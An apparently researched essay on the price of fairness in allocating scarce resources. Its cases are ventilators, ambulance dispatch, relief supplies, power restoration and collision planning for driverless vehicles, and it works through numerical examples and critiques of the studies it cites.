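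A SOFA rule gives the ventilator to the less sick of the two patients, and an average of 1.00 of them survive. If the sicker patient gets it instead, an average of 1.30 survive. A simulation that counts every refused patient as dead would score these choices at 0.90 and 0.70, and so would rank the SOFA rule higher even though it saves fewer lives.

Riviello and colleagues argue that few of their patients were like the less sick patient, because doctors during the surge used ventilators only after other treatments had failed. That may be true of Boston in April 2020, but in a hospital that puts patients on ventilators earlier, a SOFA rule could do worse than a lottery even if every simulation of this kind showed it doing better.

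## Distributing relief, ambulances and repair crews

Ventilator rules apply to patients who have already reached a hospital, but after an earthquake or a storm, someone must first decide which places get ambulances, supplies and repair crews. Some places take far more time and resources to serve because a bridge is down or the nearest working hospital is an hour away. A program designed to help as many people as possible will send aid where it is easiest to deliver, and may leave a remote district with nothing. Planners who find this unfair give the remote district some protection, which usually means fewer people get help in total.

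### A town and a valley

Suppose a county has 1,000 minutes of ambulance time left before nightfall. A town has 60 casualties, who take 20 minutes each to move. A valley has 20 casualties, who take 100 minutes each because the road is long. All 80 have similar injuries, so it doesn't matter here how each place triages its own casualties.

If every ambulance goes to the town, 50 people reach hospital, none of them from the valley. No other plan moves more people, because moving one person from the valley takes as long as moving five from the town.

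Max-min fairness means choosing the allocation that makes the worst-served party as well off as possible. Here the parties are the town and the valley, and we can measure how well each is served by the share of its casualties who get moved. If the shares differ, the program can raise the smaller one by shifting minutes from the other place, so it ends with equal shares. Moving a share *f* of the casualties in each place takes 1,200*f* minutes in the town and 2,000*f* in the valley. With 1,000 minutes, *f* is about 31%, and 25 people reach hospital.

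The price of fairness is the fraction of the largest possible total that a fair allocation gives up:

(50 − 25) / 50 = 50%

A guaranteed minimum share, or floor, causes a smaller drop in the number of people moved. If the valley is guaranteed transport for 10% of its casualties, moving those two people takes 200 minutes. The other 800 minutes are enough to move 40 people from the town, for a total of 42. Each further percentage point on the floor lowers the total by another 0.8 people.

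Proportional fairness lies between max-min fairness and maximizing the total. An allocation is proportionally fair if switching to any other would produce percentage gains and losses that add up to zero or less across all parties. When there is a single budget to divide, this means giving each party an equal share. If the town and the valley get 500 minutes each, 25 people leave the town and 5 leave the valley. Sending one fewer ambulance to the valley and using the time for the town would cut the valley's total by 20% and raise the town's by 20%, so the changes add up to zero, even though four more people would reach hospital.

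If the parties are the 80 casualties instead of the two places, each casualty gets an equal share of the budget, so the town gets 750 minutes and the valley 250.

| Rule | Moved from the town | Moved from the valley | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| 10% floor for the valley | 40 | 2 | 42 | 16% |
| Proportional fairness between people | 37.5 | 2.5 | 40 | 20% |
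| Proportional fairness between places | 25 | 5 | 30 | 40% |
| Max-min fairness (equal shares) | 18.75 | 6.25 | 25 | 50% |

(Fractions of a person are averages over many such evenings.)

Proportional fairness between places ignores how many people are in each place. If the town had 600 casualties, it would still get 500 minutes, and each casualty there would have a 4% chance of being moved, compared with 25% in the valley. A designer can end up with this rule just because the database has one row per place.

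Floors have a different weakness, which is that they can become impossible to meet as the number of casualties grows. With 600 casualties in the town, meeting a 10% floor in both places would take 1,200 minutes for the town alone. No plan can do this, and the program may return nothing unless its designer has programmed it to lower the floor. The highest floor the ambulances could meet in both places is about 7%.

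A casualty in the valley is morally like Taurek's David, who needs as much of the drug as five other people put together. But the argument from equal prospects, which favoured sending the lifeboat to the larger group, is weaker here because people in the valley know where they live. A policy of moving the largest number gives them no chance in any disaster like this one. If everyone in the county were equally likely to be hurt in either place, the same policy would give each casualty a 62.5% chance, twice their chance under equal shares, and would be much easier to justify to them.

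The price of fairness also depends on travel time. If a field hospital cut the valley's journey from 100 minutes to 40, equal shares would move 40 people and the price of fairness would fall to 20%, and if the journey took 20 minutes, it would fall to zero.

### How much fairness can cost

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, which appeared in 2011, asked how large the loss could be if we know nothing about a problem except the number of parties, *n*. They assumed that the best outcome each party could get, if the planner cared about nobody else, is worth the same for all of them. The price of max-min fairness is then at most

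1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)²

and the price of proportional fairness is at most

1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n*

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) shows that the first limit can be reached for any number of parties, *n*, but the second only when *n* is a perfect square. For other values of *n*, the paper gives a slightly lower limit.

| Parties | Max-min fairness | Proportional fairness, original limit | Proportional fairness, exact limit |
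|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% | 46.7% |

These worst cases arise only with an unlucky combination of repair times. Suppose a repair team has 100 hours to divide among nine villages of equal size. Five are close by and need 20 hours each for full repair, while four are remote and need 100 hours each. The team can repair the most by completing the five close villages. Under max-min fairness, it repairs 20% of each village, equivalent to 1.8 whole villages. The loss is 64%, the maximum for nine parties. If the remote villages needed only 30 hours each, the team would repair 45% of each village under max-min fairness, and the loss would be 18%.

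Equal shares cause a 50% loss in the example of the town and the valley, although the limits for two parties are 11% or less. Those limits assume that the parties have equal best outcomes, but the town's best outcome is 50 people moved and the valley's is 10. Cao and colleagues also worked out limits for parties with unequal best outcomes, and found that the loss can be greatest when one party has a very large best outcome and all the others have very small ones, which is roughly the situation of a big city surrounded by hamlets.

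A designer could make the best outcomes equal by scoring each place as a percentage of its own best. Moving ten people from the valley would then score 100%, the same as moving fifty from the town. Every way of dividing the minutes would have the same total score, so the price of fairness would be zero by this measure, even though up to forty fewer people would reach hospital. Cao and colleagues accept such rescaling where scores express only the parties' preferences, but reject it where the units mean something in themselves, as years of life do. The number of people moved is surely another such unit.

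### A floor for every zone in Memphis

*Equity-Aware Ambulance Dispatch after Earthquakes*, a 2026 conference poster by Sen Gupta, Saad and colleagues, applies a floor to ambulance dispatch. It models a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Shelby County, Tennessee, which contains Memphis. The twelve-hour scenario has eight working hospitals and 3,618 casualties across 201 zones.

Their program uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest-scoring plan within given limits. Each casualty who reaches hospital adds to the score by an amount that depends on the triage category and shrinks as the hours pass. The limits include the available ambulance time and the floor, which requires the plan to move at least 18% of the casualties in every zone. Sen Gupta and colleagues compared the result with two simple rules, sending ambulances by proximity and serving people in order of arrival.

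| Measure | Program with the floor | Nearest first | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties treated | 29.4% | 28.3% | 28.8% |
| Share treated in the worst-served zone | 17.4% | 0.01% | 4.4% |
| Survival score per patient | 5.09 | 5.03 | 3.77 |

The nearest-first rule left 79 of the 201 zones with less than 1% of their casualties treated. The floor eliminated these gaps and treated about 40 more people in total. But it left 100 zones with fewer than 20% of their casualties treated, compared with 95 under the nearest-first rule, so about half the county was at or near the minimum.

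Sen Gupta and colleagues conclude that "equity improves survival" and that their results don't support the usual assumption that fairness reduces efficiency. Their comparison can't show this. A program without a floor can choose any plan that satisfies the floor, as well as many others, so its best total score must be at least as high. The program with the floor beat the rules of thumb, despite the floor, because it searched thousands of possible plans for a good one.

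The town and the valley show how the mistake can arise. Suppose the county's dispatchers answer calls in order, and three calls come from the town for every one from the valley. Moving four people then takes 160 minutes, so they can move 25 people in 1,000 minutes. The program with a 10% floor moves 42 in the same time. Someone who compared only those two figures would credit the floor with the 17 extra people, but removing it would get another 8 to hospital.

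To measure how much the floor lowers the total score in Memphis, the researchers would need to rerun their program with the floor at zero and compare the totals. The program solves in seconds, so they could also try 5%, 10% and 15% and plot the results. The poster's "Equity-Efficiency Frontier" chart doesn't show this effect, because it plots how evenly each method spreads service. The comparison needs totals because a limit such as the floor can never raise the best total but can raise the average per patient, for example by making the program move fewer people who are all badly hurt.

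The size of the reported gain is also uncertain. The headline figure is 2.0%, but a score of 5.09 is only 1.2% higher than 5.03. Since the score is above 1, it can't be a probability of survival, and converting it into a number of lives would require knowing how the researchers weighted the triage categories.

The poster's inequality figures also conflict. They are Gini index values, which are 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one party gets everything.

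| Where the figure appears | Program with the floor | Nearest first | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results table, comparing zones | 0.337 | 0.539 | 0.259 |
| Chart, weighted by casualties | 0.252 | 0.148 | 0.509 |

The main claim, that the floor reduced inequality by 38%, comes from the first row. In the second row, the nearest-first rule is the most equal of the three. This may be a labelling error, but both rows could be right. A Gini index can't be lower than the share of people who get nothing, so an index of 0.148 would mean that the 79 neglected zones held at most about 15% of the casualties, or roughly 540 people. Those zones would be sparsely populated ones on the edge of the county. In that case the floor makes service more equal between zones but less equal between casualties, and the claim depends on giving a zone with seven casualties as much weight as one with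 seventy. The researchers had submitted a paper to the journal *Safety Science*, but no published version that would settle the question seems to have appeared.

A planner might still reasonably accept a small loss of survival to avoid abandoning 79 zones, and the true loss from the floor in Memphis may well be small. But anyone who adopts the floor based on the poster would not know how large that loss is.

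The protection a floor gives also depends on the zone boundaries. If the county merged the town and the valley into one zone of 80 casualties, a 10% floor would require moving eight people, and the program could take all eight from the town. A planner can test for this by splitting and merging zones and checking who loses protection.

The Memphis program plans with the locations of all casualties already given, whereas real dispatchers learn of them one call at a time. *A Dispatching Model for Server-to-Customer Systems That Balances Efficiency and Equity* covers this second case and compares four limits that a dispatch system might have to respect, two that protect patients and two that protect ambulance crews. Fairness between crews can also leave patients worse off, if the best-placed ambulance is held back because its crew has already had a busy day.

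### Sharing out supplies

Dividing food, blankets or tents fairly can leave the number of people helped almost unchanged. If a depot has 500 blankets and the trucks can deliver all of them, 500 people get a blanket however the depot divides them.

Suppose a depot has 500 blankets for two shelters, one with 400 people and the other with 600, and each person needs one. If the depot supplies everyone in the first shelter, it has 100 blankets left for the second, enough for one person in six. If it divides the blankets in proportion to the number of people, half the people in each shelter get one. The average unmet need is 50% under both plans, but the first is more unequal. If we pick two people at random and compare the unmet need in their shelters, the average gap is 40 percentage points under the first plan and zero under the second.

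Mostajabdaveh, Salman and Gutjahr (2025), in *A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Fast and Equitable Last-Mile Relief Aid Distribution*, combine these two measures, average unmet need and the average gap between people, into one score. Their program decides how much each shelter gets and which route each truck takes, and it searches for plans that keep both this score and total travel time low. They give the example of the February 2023 earthquakes, which killed more than 54,000 people in Turkey and Syria. In the early hours, the provinces of Hatay and Adıyaman had large unmet need, while Maraş and Gaziantep fared better.

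In tests on data from an earlier earthquake in Van, in eastern Turkey, and on predicted damage in the Kartal district of Istanbul, the program reduced inequity by 34% "without compromising efficiency". Here that means without increasing the time that trucks spend travelling. *Models for relief routing* (Huang, Smilowitz and Balcik, 2012) distinguishes efficiency, which concerns cost, from efficacy, which is how quickly and fully supplies reach people, and equity, which is whether everyone gets comparable service. The 34% figure doesn't measure how many people went without supplies.

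The claim is more believable than the one about Memphis, because many routes take almost the same time, so a program can pick the fairest of them with little delay. Mostajabdaveh and colleagues also found that this depends on how long the trucks can be out. When the time limit was very tight or very loose, choosing the fairest of the plans that delivered the most worked well. With a moderate limit, this approach led to inequitable results, and planners had to balance the two aims. A likely reason is that a very tight limit leaves few plans to choose from, and a very loose one lets the trucks deliver everything anywhere. In between, the quickest way to unload the last few pallets is to leave them at the nearest shelter, regardless of who is there.

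Agencies also have to decide where to store supplies before they know where a disaster will strike. Eizenhendler (2026), in *Balancing effectiveness and equity in the face of uncertainty*, argues that existing models give little justification for how they measure fairness across possible disasters. The problem resembles the dispute between ex ante and ex post contractualism. Suppose a flood will hit two districts, and a plan sends every relief kit to the north district if the east bank breaks and to the south district if the west bank breaks. If both breaks are equally likely, each district can expect half the kits, so the plan is perfectly fair by a measure based on averages, even though one district will get nothing whichever bank breaks. Eizenhendler first states which properties a measure of fairness should have, then derives the formula from them. The study also finds that moving stock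 between places after the disaster is especially valuable when budgets are tight and uncertainty is high. That makes sense, since an agency that can move supplies later depends less on its initial forecast.

### Restoring power

Electricity companies generally repair the high-voltage backbone first, along with lines to hospitals, water plants and other critical services. Then they make repairs that will quickly restore a lot of demand. Small or isolated communities can therefore wait much longer than others. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that schedules repair crews and plans how to share power from local generators and batteries over the first 24 hours.

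The model works in stages and uses two ideas of fairness. Horizontal fairness aims for every point in the network to get a similar fraction of the electricity it needs. Vertical fairness gives more weight to shortfalls in communities that are less able to cope, as measured by a social vulnerability index.

1. It finds the plan with the lowest total cost, as a benchmark.
2. It finds a plan that is horizontally fair, with a setting for how strongly to favour badly served places.
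3. It then makes the worst shortfall, weighted by vulnerability, as small as possible. Each place must keep a chosen fraction of the service it had in the horizontally fair plan, which acts as a floor, and the planner can also limit the extra cost.

Mao and colleagues tested the model on a standard network with 33 connection points, using illustrative vulnerability scores. They found two sources of unfairness that needed different remedies. Sharing out electricity differently can't help an area that is cut off, so a crew has to repair its line sooner. If an area is connected but short of power, the operator can send it more without changing the repair schedule. A floor that ignores this difference may require service that a cut-off area can't receive.

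Some of the plans that favoured vulnerable communities met both standards of fairness at a lower cost than the horizontally fair plan. As in Memphis, this doesn't mean that fairness saved money, because the horizontally fair plan wasn't the cheapest. But Mao and colleagues also calculated the cheapest plan, so an operator who uses their method can see how much fairness adds to the cost.

More surprisingly, a strong emphasis on horizontal fairness sometimes reduced efficiency less than a moderate one did. Mao and colleagues think differences in demand between places help explain this, since their fairness measure uses the fraction of each place's demand that is met, while efficiency depends on the amount met. For example, a crew might have 60 hours to reconnect homes in a village and a town. The village has 10 homes that take 5 crew-hours each, and the town has 100 homes that take 1 crew-hour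 each.

| Rule | Homes in the village | Homes in the town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most homes | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Largest sum of the two percentages | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Proportional fairness between places | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Equal percentages | 4 | 40 | 44 |

Each of the last three rules gives more weight to the worse-served place than the one before, and the total rises with each. It starts low because adding up percentages counts 10 homes in the village as much as 100 in the town. Requiring equal percentages partly corrects this by sending the crew back to the town. If both places had 100 homes, the first two rules would agree, and giving more weight to the worse-served place would always mean fewer homes in total.

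A power company can also overlook the number of people affected if it measures efficiency by the share of total electricity demand served. Mao and colleagues use this measure, as utilities often do, but a factory may use as much electricity as hundreds of homes. To check whether a restoration program accounts for the number of people, a tester can change the number of households at one point in the network from 5 to 500, keep the demand there the same, and see whether the repair order changes.

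### A single setting for the balance

Most methods for balancing fairness against total benefit have a setting that is hard to interpret. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, criticize a family of rules that includes proportional fairness for this. Setting α to 0 gives the largest total benefit, setting it to 1 gives proportional fairness, and raising it further brings the rule closer to max-min fairness. An emergency manager has no obvious way to decide whether 1.5 or 3 is right for a particular county. Chen and Hooker also object to using equality as a stand-in for fairness, because a Gini index can improve by the same amount when money moves between millionaires as when it moves to the very poor.

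They prefer a rule from Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, whose one setting, Δ, is in the same units as the benefit itself. For two parties with benefits *u*₁ and *u*₂, the score of a plan is

- 2 × the smaller benefit + Δ, if the benefits differ by Δ or less
- *u*₁ + *u*₂, if they differ by more than Δ

The score depends only on the worse-off party when the parties are close, and is a plain sum when they are far apart. The extra Δ in the first line keeps the score from jumping when a plan moves from one case to the other. With Δ at zero, the rule always picks the largest total, and with a large enough Δ it becomes max-min fairness. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017) adapts the rule to kidney exchange, where patients swap willing but incompatible donors,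 and leaves the value of Δ to policymakers.

Chen and Hooker's motivating example is a storm that brings down a power grid. Crews that start in the city restore the most homes quickly, but people in the countryside may face very long blackouts. As an invented illustration, suppose the city and the countryside have equal populations and there are two possible plans for the first 48 hours.

| Plan | Hours of power, countryside | Hours of power, city | Score if Δ is 10 hours | Score if Δ is 20 hours |
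|---|---|---|---|---|
| City first | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Balanced | 18 | 22 | 46 | 56 |

The balanced plan gives each person in the countryside 8 more hours and takes 18 from each person in the city. With Δ at 10, that loss is too large and the crews start in the city, but with Δ at 20 they follow the balanced plan. The choice changes when Δ is 14 hours, so a manager can set Δ by looking at a few such comparisons and deciding which sacrifices are acceptable.

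Hooker and Williams extended the rule to groups of different sizes by counting each person in a group. In this example, the balanced plan then wins whenever

Δ > 22 − 8 × (population of the countryside ÷ population of the city)

With equal populations, this gives 14 hours again. If the city is nine times larger, Δ has to be above about 21 hours for the rule to choose the balanced plan. This threshold never exceeds 22 hours, however large the city is. A manager who sets Δ at 24 hours will therefore get the balanced plan whether the city has ten thousand people or ten million. Population affects the choice only when Δ is small, and nothing on the screen shows when it stops having an effect. A tester can find where this happens by fixing Δ, multiplying the city's population by 10 and then by 100, and checking whether the plan changes.

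Chen and Hooker found a different fault in the original rule. With more than two parties, it treats everyone within Δ of the worst-off as if they were equally badly off. If Δ is 5 and three districts get 10, 12 and 15 hours of power, the score is the same as if all three got 10 hours. The program could therefore choose either plan, although the first is better for two districts and worse for none. Chen and Hooker's version settles the worst-off party's benefit first, then repeats the calculation for the next worst-off, and so on, until it reaches a party more than Δ above the worst-off. It then distributes the remaining benefit to make the total as large as possible.

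Chen and Hooker tried this on a health budget with 33 groups of patients, using old cost data that they warn against relying on. As Δ rose from zero, money moved from heart bypass surgery to kidney dialysis, which costs more for each year of life but goes to patients who are very badly off without it. The average benefit fell from 7.54 quality-adjusted life years per patient to 5.94 at its lowest, a 21% loss. It did not fall steadily, and in one version of the calculation it was 5.94 at Δ = 14 but 6.31 at Δ = 16. Chen and Hooker point out that the higher setting was better for both fairness and average benefit, so a planner who tried only the lower one would have given up benefit without gaining fairness.

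They also used the rule to choose sites for emergency shelters and assign 50 neighbourhoods to them, counting a shorter trip as a greater benefit. They adapted the test cases from old warehouse-location problems. As Δ increased, several badly placed neighbourhoods got closer shelters, and some well-placed ones had to travel further. The worst-placed neighbourhoods soon stopped improving because none of the candidate sites was near them. Raising Δ further couldn't help those people, though adding candidate sites might.

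## Programming a vehicle for a collision it cannot avoid

A driverless vehicle has a fraction of a second to choose a path, and it often can't tell how many people are in front of it or which of them a given path would hurt, so its software works with risks instead. Whether the number of people affects the choice depends on how the software combines those risks, which regulators have mostly left to manufacturers.

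### How a planner picks a path

The planner is the part of the software that chooses where the vehicle goes next. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner whose ethical weights can be inspected. This planner does four things at every time step.

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user nearby.
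2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a set maximum risk falls to a lower level, and the vehicle takes it only if there is nothing better.
3. It gives each path in the best available level a cost, which combines risk, journey time and comfort. If no path is fully valid, only risk counts.
4. It takes the path with the lowest cost and starts again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from another program, which predicts where everyone is heading. Harm is a number from 0 to 1, based on the chance of serious injury in American crash records, given the speeds, weights, angle and point of impact. If a path has a 2% chance of hitting a cyclist, at a speed that would seriously injure them half the time, the cyclist's risk is 0.01. The formula ignores age and gender, and Geisslinger and colleagues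 deliberately avoid ranking death against a lifelong disability.

Four terms make up the cost of risk.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Total risk | Everyone's risks added up, then divided by the number of road users |
| Equality | The average difference in risk between any two road users |
| Worst case | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | A discount on the risk to people who helped cause the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules |

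Dividing by the number of road users doesn't change which of two paths has the lower total risk, because the same people are nearby either way. But it does change how much risk counts against journey time. If a pedestrian faces a risk of 0.01 on an otherwise empty street, the total-risk term is 0.01. If nine other people are standing safely nearby, it falls to 0.001. The planner might therefore pass closer to the pedestrian on the busy street to save the same few seconds. Geisslinger and colleagues divide to keep the term on the same scale in light and heavy traffic, and the maximum acceptable risk limits how close the vehicle can go.

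The published formula for the responsibility discount is a plain sum, while the formula for total risk is an average. Suppose there are ten road users, and one who ran a red light gets a discount of a half. That person's risk adds a tenth of its value to a path's cost, and the discount subtracts half of its value, so on these two terms the cost falls as the path endangers them more. Geisslinger and colleagues intend the discount never to make the planner seek out a higher risk for anyone, so their software presumably scales both terms the same way. A vehicle programmed with the formulas as printed could steer towards careless pedestrians on crowded streets.

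The planner also assigns one risk to each road user, and counts a vehicle as one road user, so a car carrying five people seems to count the same as a car carrying one. Cameras often can't see passengers, but a designer could at least use typical occupancy, such as more people in a minibus than in a car.

Other planners leave out more. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticises recent planners for measuring risk only from the vehicle's own point of view. A cyclist who can't predict what the vehicle will do may face a different risk from the one the vehicle calculates, and the study found that such differences are common. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains a driving program in two modes. The "ethical" mode uses average risk and equality, much as Geisslinger and colleagues do. The "selfish"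 mode counts only the risk to the vehicle itself, so endangering ten pedestrians counts no more than endangering one.

### Four people at 10% or one at 20%

Suppose an empty driverless van can't stop in time and can take only two paths. Path A would give each of four people a 10% risk of death, and path B would give one other person a 20% risk.

| What the rule minimises | Path A | Path B | Choice |
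|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths (total risk) | 0.40 | 0.20 | B |
| Risk to the worst-off person | 0.10 | 0.20 | A |
| Average difference in risk between two people | 0.04 | 0.08 | A |
| Chance that anyone dies, if the four risks are independent | 0.34 | 0.20 | B |
| Chance that anyone dies, if the four would all live or all die | 0.10 | 0.20 | A |

In a hundred such emergencies, the total-risk rule leads to 20 deaths on average and the worst-off rule to 40. The worst-off rule would still choose Path A if there were forty people on it, even though the expected number of deaths would be 4, compared with 0.2 on Path B. Someone who compares only one person's claim with another's would accept this, because nobody on Path A faces as high a risk as the person on Path B. Limited aggregation would probably favour Path B, since a 10% risk of death seems close enough to a 20% risk for the smaller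 risks to be added together.

The last two rows show how a designer could ignore numbers without meaning to. Expected deaths are the same whether the four people are scattered or standing together at a bus stop. But a planner that minimises the chance of a fatal crash treats the group at the bus stop as a single obstacle, whether it has four people or forty.

In the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues describe, the total-risk term, after dividing by the five people, is 0.08 for Path A and 0.04 for Path B. The equality term is 0.04 for Path A and 0.08 for Path B. The worst-case term is the same for both paths if a collision on either would be fatal. The two paths therefore tie when total risk and equality have equal weight. With the same weights, the planner would choose Path A if three people were on it, but would switch to Path B if there were five people on Path A.

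Changing the weights moves that tipping point.

| Weights | People at 10% who balance one person at 20% |
|---|---|
| Total risk only | 2 |
| Total risk and equality, equal weights | 4 |
| Equality weighted double | 6 |
| Worst-off person's risk only | No number is enough |

Regulators would find these numbers easier to discuss than the weights. The usual test of adding people to one group would reveal the tipping point, and testers should repeat it with passengers in a car.

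The maximum acceptable risk can override the weights. If the limit were 15%, Path B would exceed it and Path A would not, so the planner would choose Path A however many people it put at risk. In practice the limit would be far below 10%, so both paths would exceed it and the planner would choose by the cost of risk alone. The limit is more likely to override the weights in ordinary driving, when one manoeuvre puts one person just over the limit and another puts many people just under it.

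### Germany's rule against offsetting victims

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission of 14 lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and others, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules. Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property. Rule 8 holds that a choice between one life and another depends on the situation, so nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.

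Rule 9 covers accidents that the vehicle can't avoid. It forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or gender, and it forbids manufacturers "to offset victims against one another". However, it allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". It also forbids people who help create the risks of road traffic from sacrificing people who don't.

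The ban on offsetting seems to conflict with the sentence after it. A van programmed to take Path B reduces the expected number of victims by putting one person in more danger than any of the other four would have faced.

The Commission's explanation starts from a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The ruling concerned the Aviation Security Act, which would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Commission thinks programming a vehicle in advance is different, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it was in the interest of even the people it later kills. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

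The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued in 2015 that lowering everyone's risk in advance does not count as offsetting, and Nida-Rümelin spoke to the Commission about dilemmas. Their argument is close to ex ante contractualism and, like the case for sending the lifeboat to the larger group, it works well when everyone faces the same odds. If each of the five people is equally likely to be in each of the five positions, everyone's risk of death is 4% when the van always takes Path B and 8% when it always takes Path A.

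Real road users don't face equal odds. Suppose some people usually walk in groups, and others, such as postal workers, usually walk alone. The table gives invented yearly risks of death per million people.

| | Human drivers | Vehicles that brake and stay in lane | Vehicles that steer towards fewer people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in groups (80% of walkers) | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| People alone (20% of walkers) | 10 | 2 | 3 |
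| Average | 10 | 2 | 1.4 |

Vehicles that steer towards fewer people lower everyone's risk compared with human drivers, though not equally, but they raise the risk for people who walk alone compared with vehicles that stay in lane. Whether they meet the Commission's condition therefore depends on the comparison. Human driving is too easy a standard, because a selfish planner could also meet it just by crashing less often. Compared with staying in lane, steering lowers the risk to each person in a group by exactly as much as it raises the risk to each person alone. Steering is then better only because more people gain than lose, so a designer would have to directly defend counting people.

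The Commission does not think its argument permits sacrificing one person to save several in an emergency. It regards any killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong, but thinks a manufacturer that did everything reasonable to reduce the risk should not be liable, just as with an airbag that kills someone. When several lives are already in immediate danger, however, it suggests that choosing the course that kills the fewest people would seem reasonable, although its members could not agree on this and asked for further study.

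This suggests a way to reconcile the two halves of rule 9. If the van is already skidding towards both groups, the program may consider how many people are in each. If it is heading for four people, it must not save them by swerving onto a pavement where someone is standing safely. Many people would accept that distinction, but a planner has no category for "standing safely". It might estimate that the person on the pavement faces a 0.1% risk before the swerve and a 20% risk after it. A programmer would have to decide how much risk someone must already face before the planner may add to it, and the Commission did not propose a figure.

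### What the law requires

Germany put some of these ideas into law in 2021. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, aimed to move driverless vehicles from testing into regular service, at first in defined areas. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering human lives, it must not weight them by personal characteristics.

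The statute omits both the ban on offsetting victims and the sentence about reducing injuries. The size of a group isn't a personal characteristic of anyone in it, so the law appears neither to require nor to forbid counting people. The duty to reduce harm gives some support to a total-risk rule, but a manufacturer using a worst-off rule could argue that that rule also reduces harm.

The European Commission (2022) adopted a similar ban on using personal characteristics in its approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Under these rules, protecting people outside the vehicle must not rank below protecting its occupants, which rules out a planner that explicitly favors occupants. Vehicles should also take account of road users' vulnerability. None of these provisions mentions the number of people at risk.

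The same rules do suggest a target based on the number of deaths, about one per ten million hours of operation. Under this measure, a crash that kills five people counts five times as much as a crash that kills one. A manufacturer can meet the target by preventing crashes, regardless of how its vehicles choose between groups in the few that remain. The emergency data that vehicles must store include the time, position and reason for the record, but not the paths the planner rejected or the risk it assigned to each person. From those records alone, an investigator couldn't tell whether the number of people at risk influenced the choice.

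UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved global rules for automated driving in June 2026. The rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, but they are not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

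According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring vehicles in use and on a safety case, a manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe. When reviewing the safety case, an approval authority could ask how the planner combines risks to different people. The standard of a competent driver doesn't settle how it should do so, because we don't usually judge drivers by whether they counted the people in front of them before swerving.

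### What the public wants

The best-known evidence on public opinion comes from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car about to kill one of two groups and asked which to spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million choices by visitors from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. German law would forbid acting on the preference for the young. The preference for larger groups was weaker in more collectivist countries.

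Critics object that the website's visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young, male and college-educated. The website also offered no way to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, added that option and found that most people wanted cars to ignore features such as age and gender. Their result weakens the finding about age more than the finding about numbers, because counting each person once is a way of treating people equally.

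The survey is also a poor guide to setting a planner's weights because every death in it was certain. A person who would save four people rather than one might still hesitate to double one person's risk to halve the expected number of deaths. Researchers could ask about that choice.

People's answers also change when they imagine being in the car. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, found in online surveys that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But they would rather ride in a car that protected its passengers above all else. They also disliked the government imposing the sacrifice, and were less willing to buy a car under such a law. Geisslinger and colleagues worry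 that these preferences give manufacturers a reason to build planners that protect passengers by shifting risk onto weaker road users.

Bonnefon and colleagues point out that a rule meant to save more lives could lead to more deaths if it puts buyers off. Suppose a country has 3,000 road deaths a year, driverless cars would prevent 90% of them, and a rule of saving the larger group would save 5 more people a year. If the rule led 1% of drivers to keep driving themselves, about 27 people would die who would otherwise have lived. The figures are invented, but the rule matters only in the rare crash with a choice of victims, while people who keep driving themselves go without the car's protection in every kind of crash. The argument is weaker for driverless taxis, because passengers choose a ride rather than a car and may never ask how it is programmed. It also assumes that stated intentions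 predict what people buy, which they often don't.

### Rare dilemmas and ordinary driving

One objection to this discussion is that such emergencies hardly ever happen. A vehicle with good sensors slows down before it has to choose between two groups, and hard braking is usually the best response. The Ethics Commission wants manufacturers to make preventing dilemmas their first priority, and it noted in 2017 that vehicles lacked the information to compare the effects of different crashes reliably. A designer would almost certainly save more people by spending a year improving the brakes than by spending it refining the choice between Path A and Path B.

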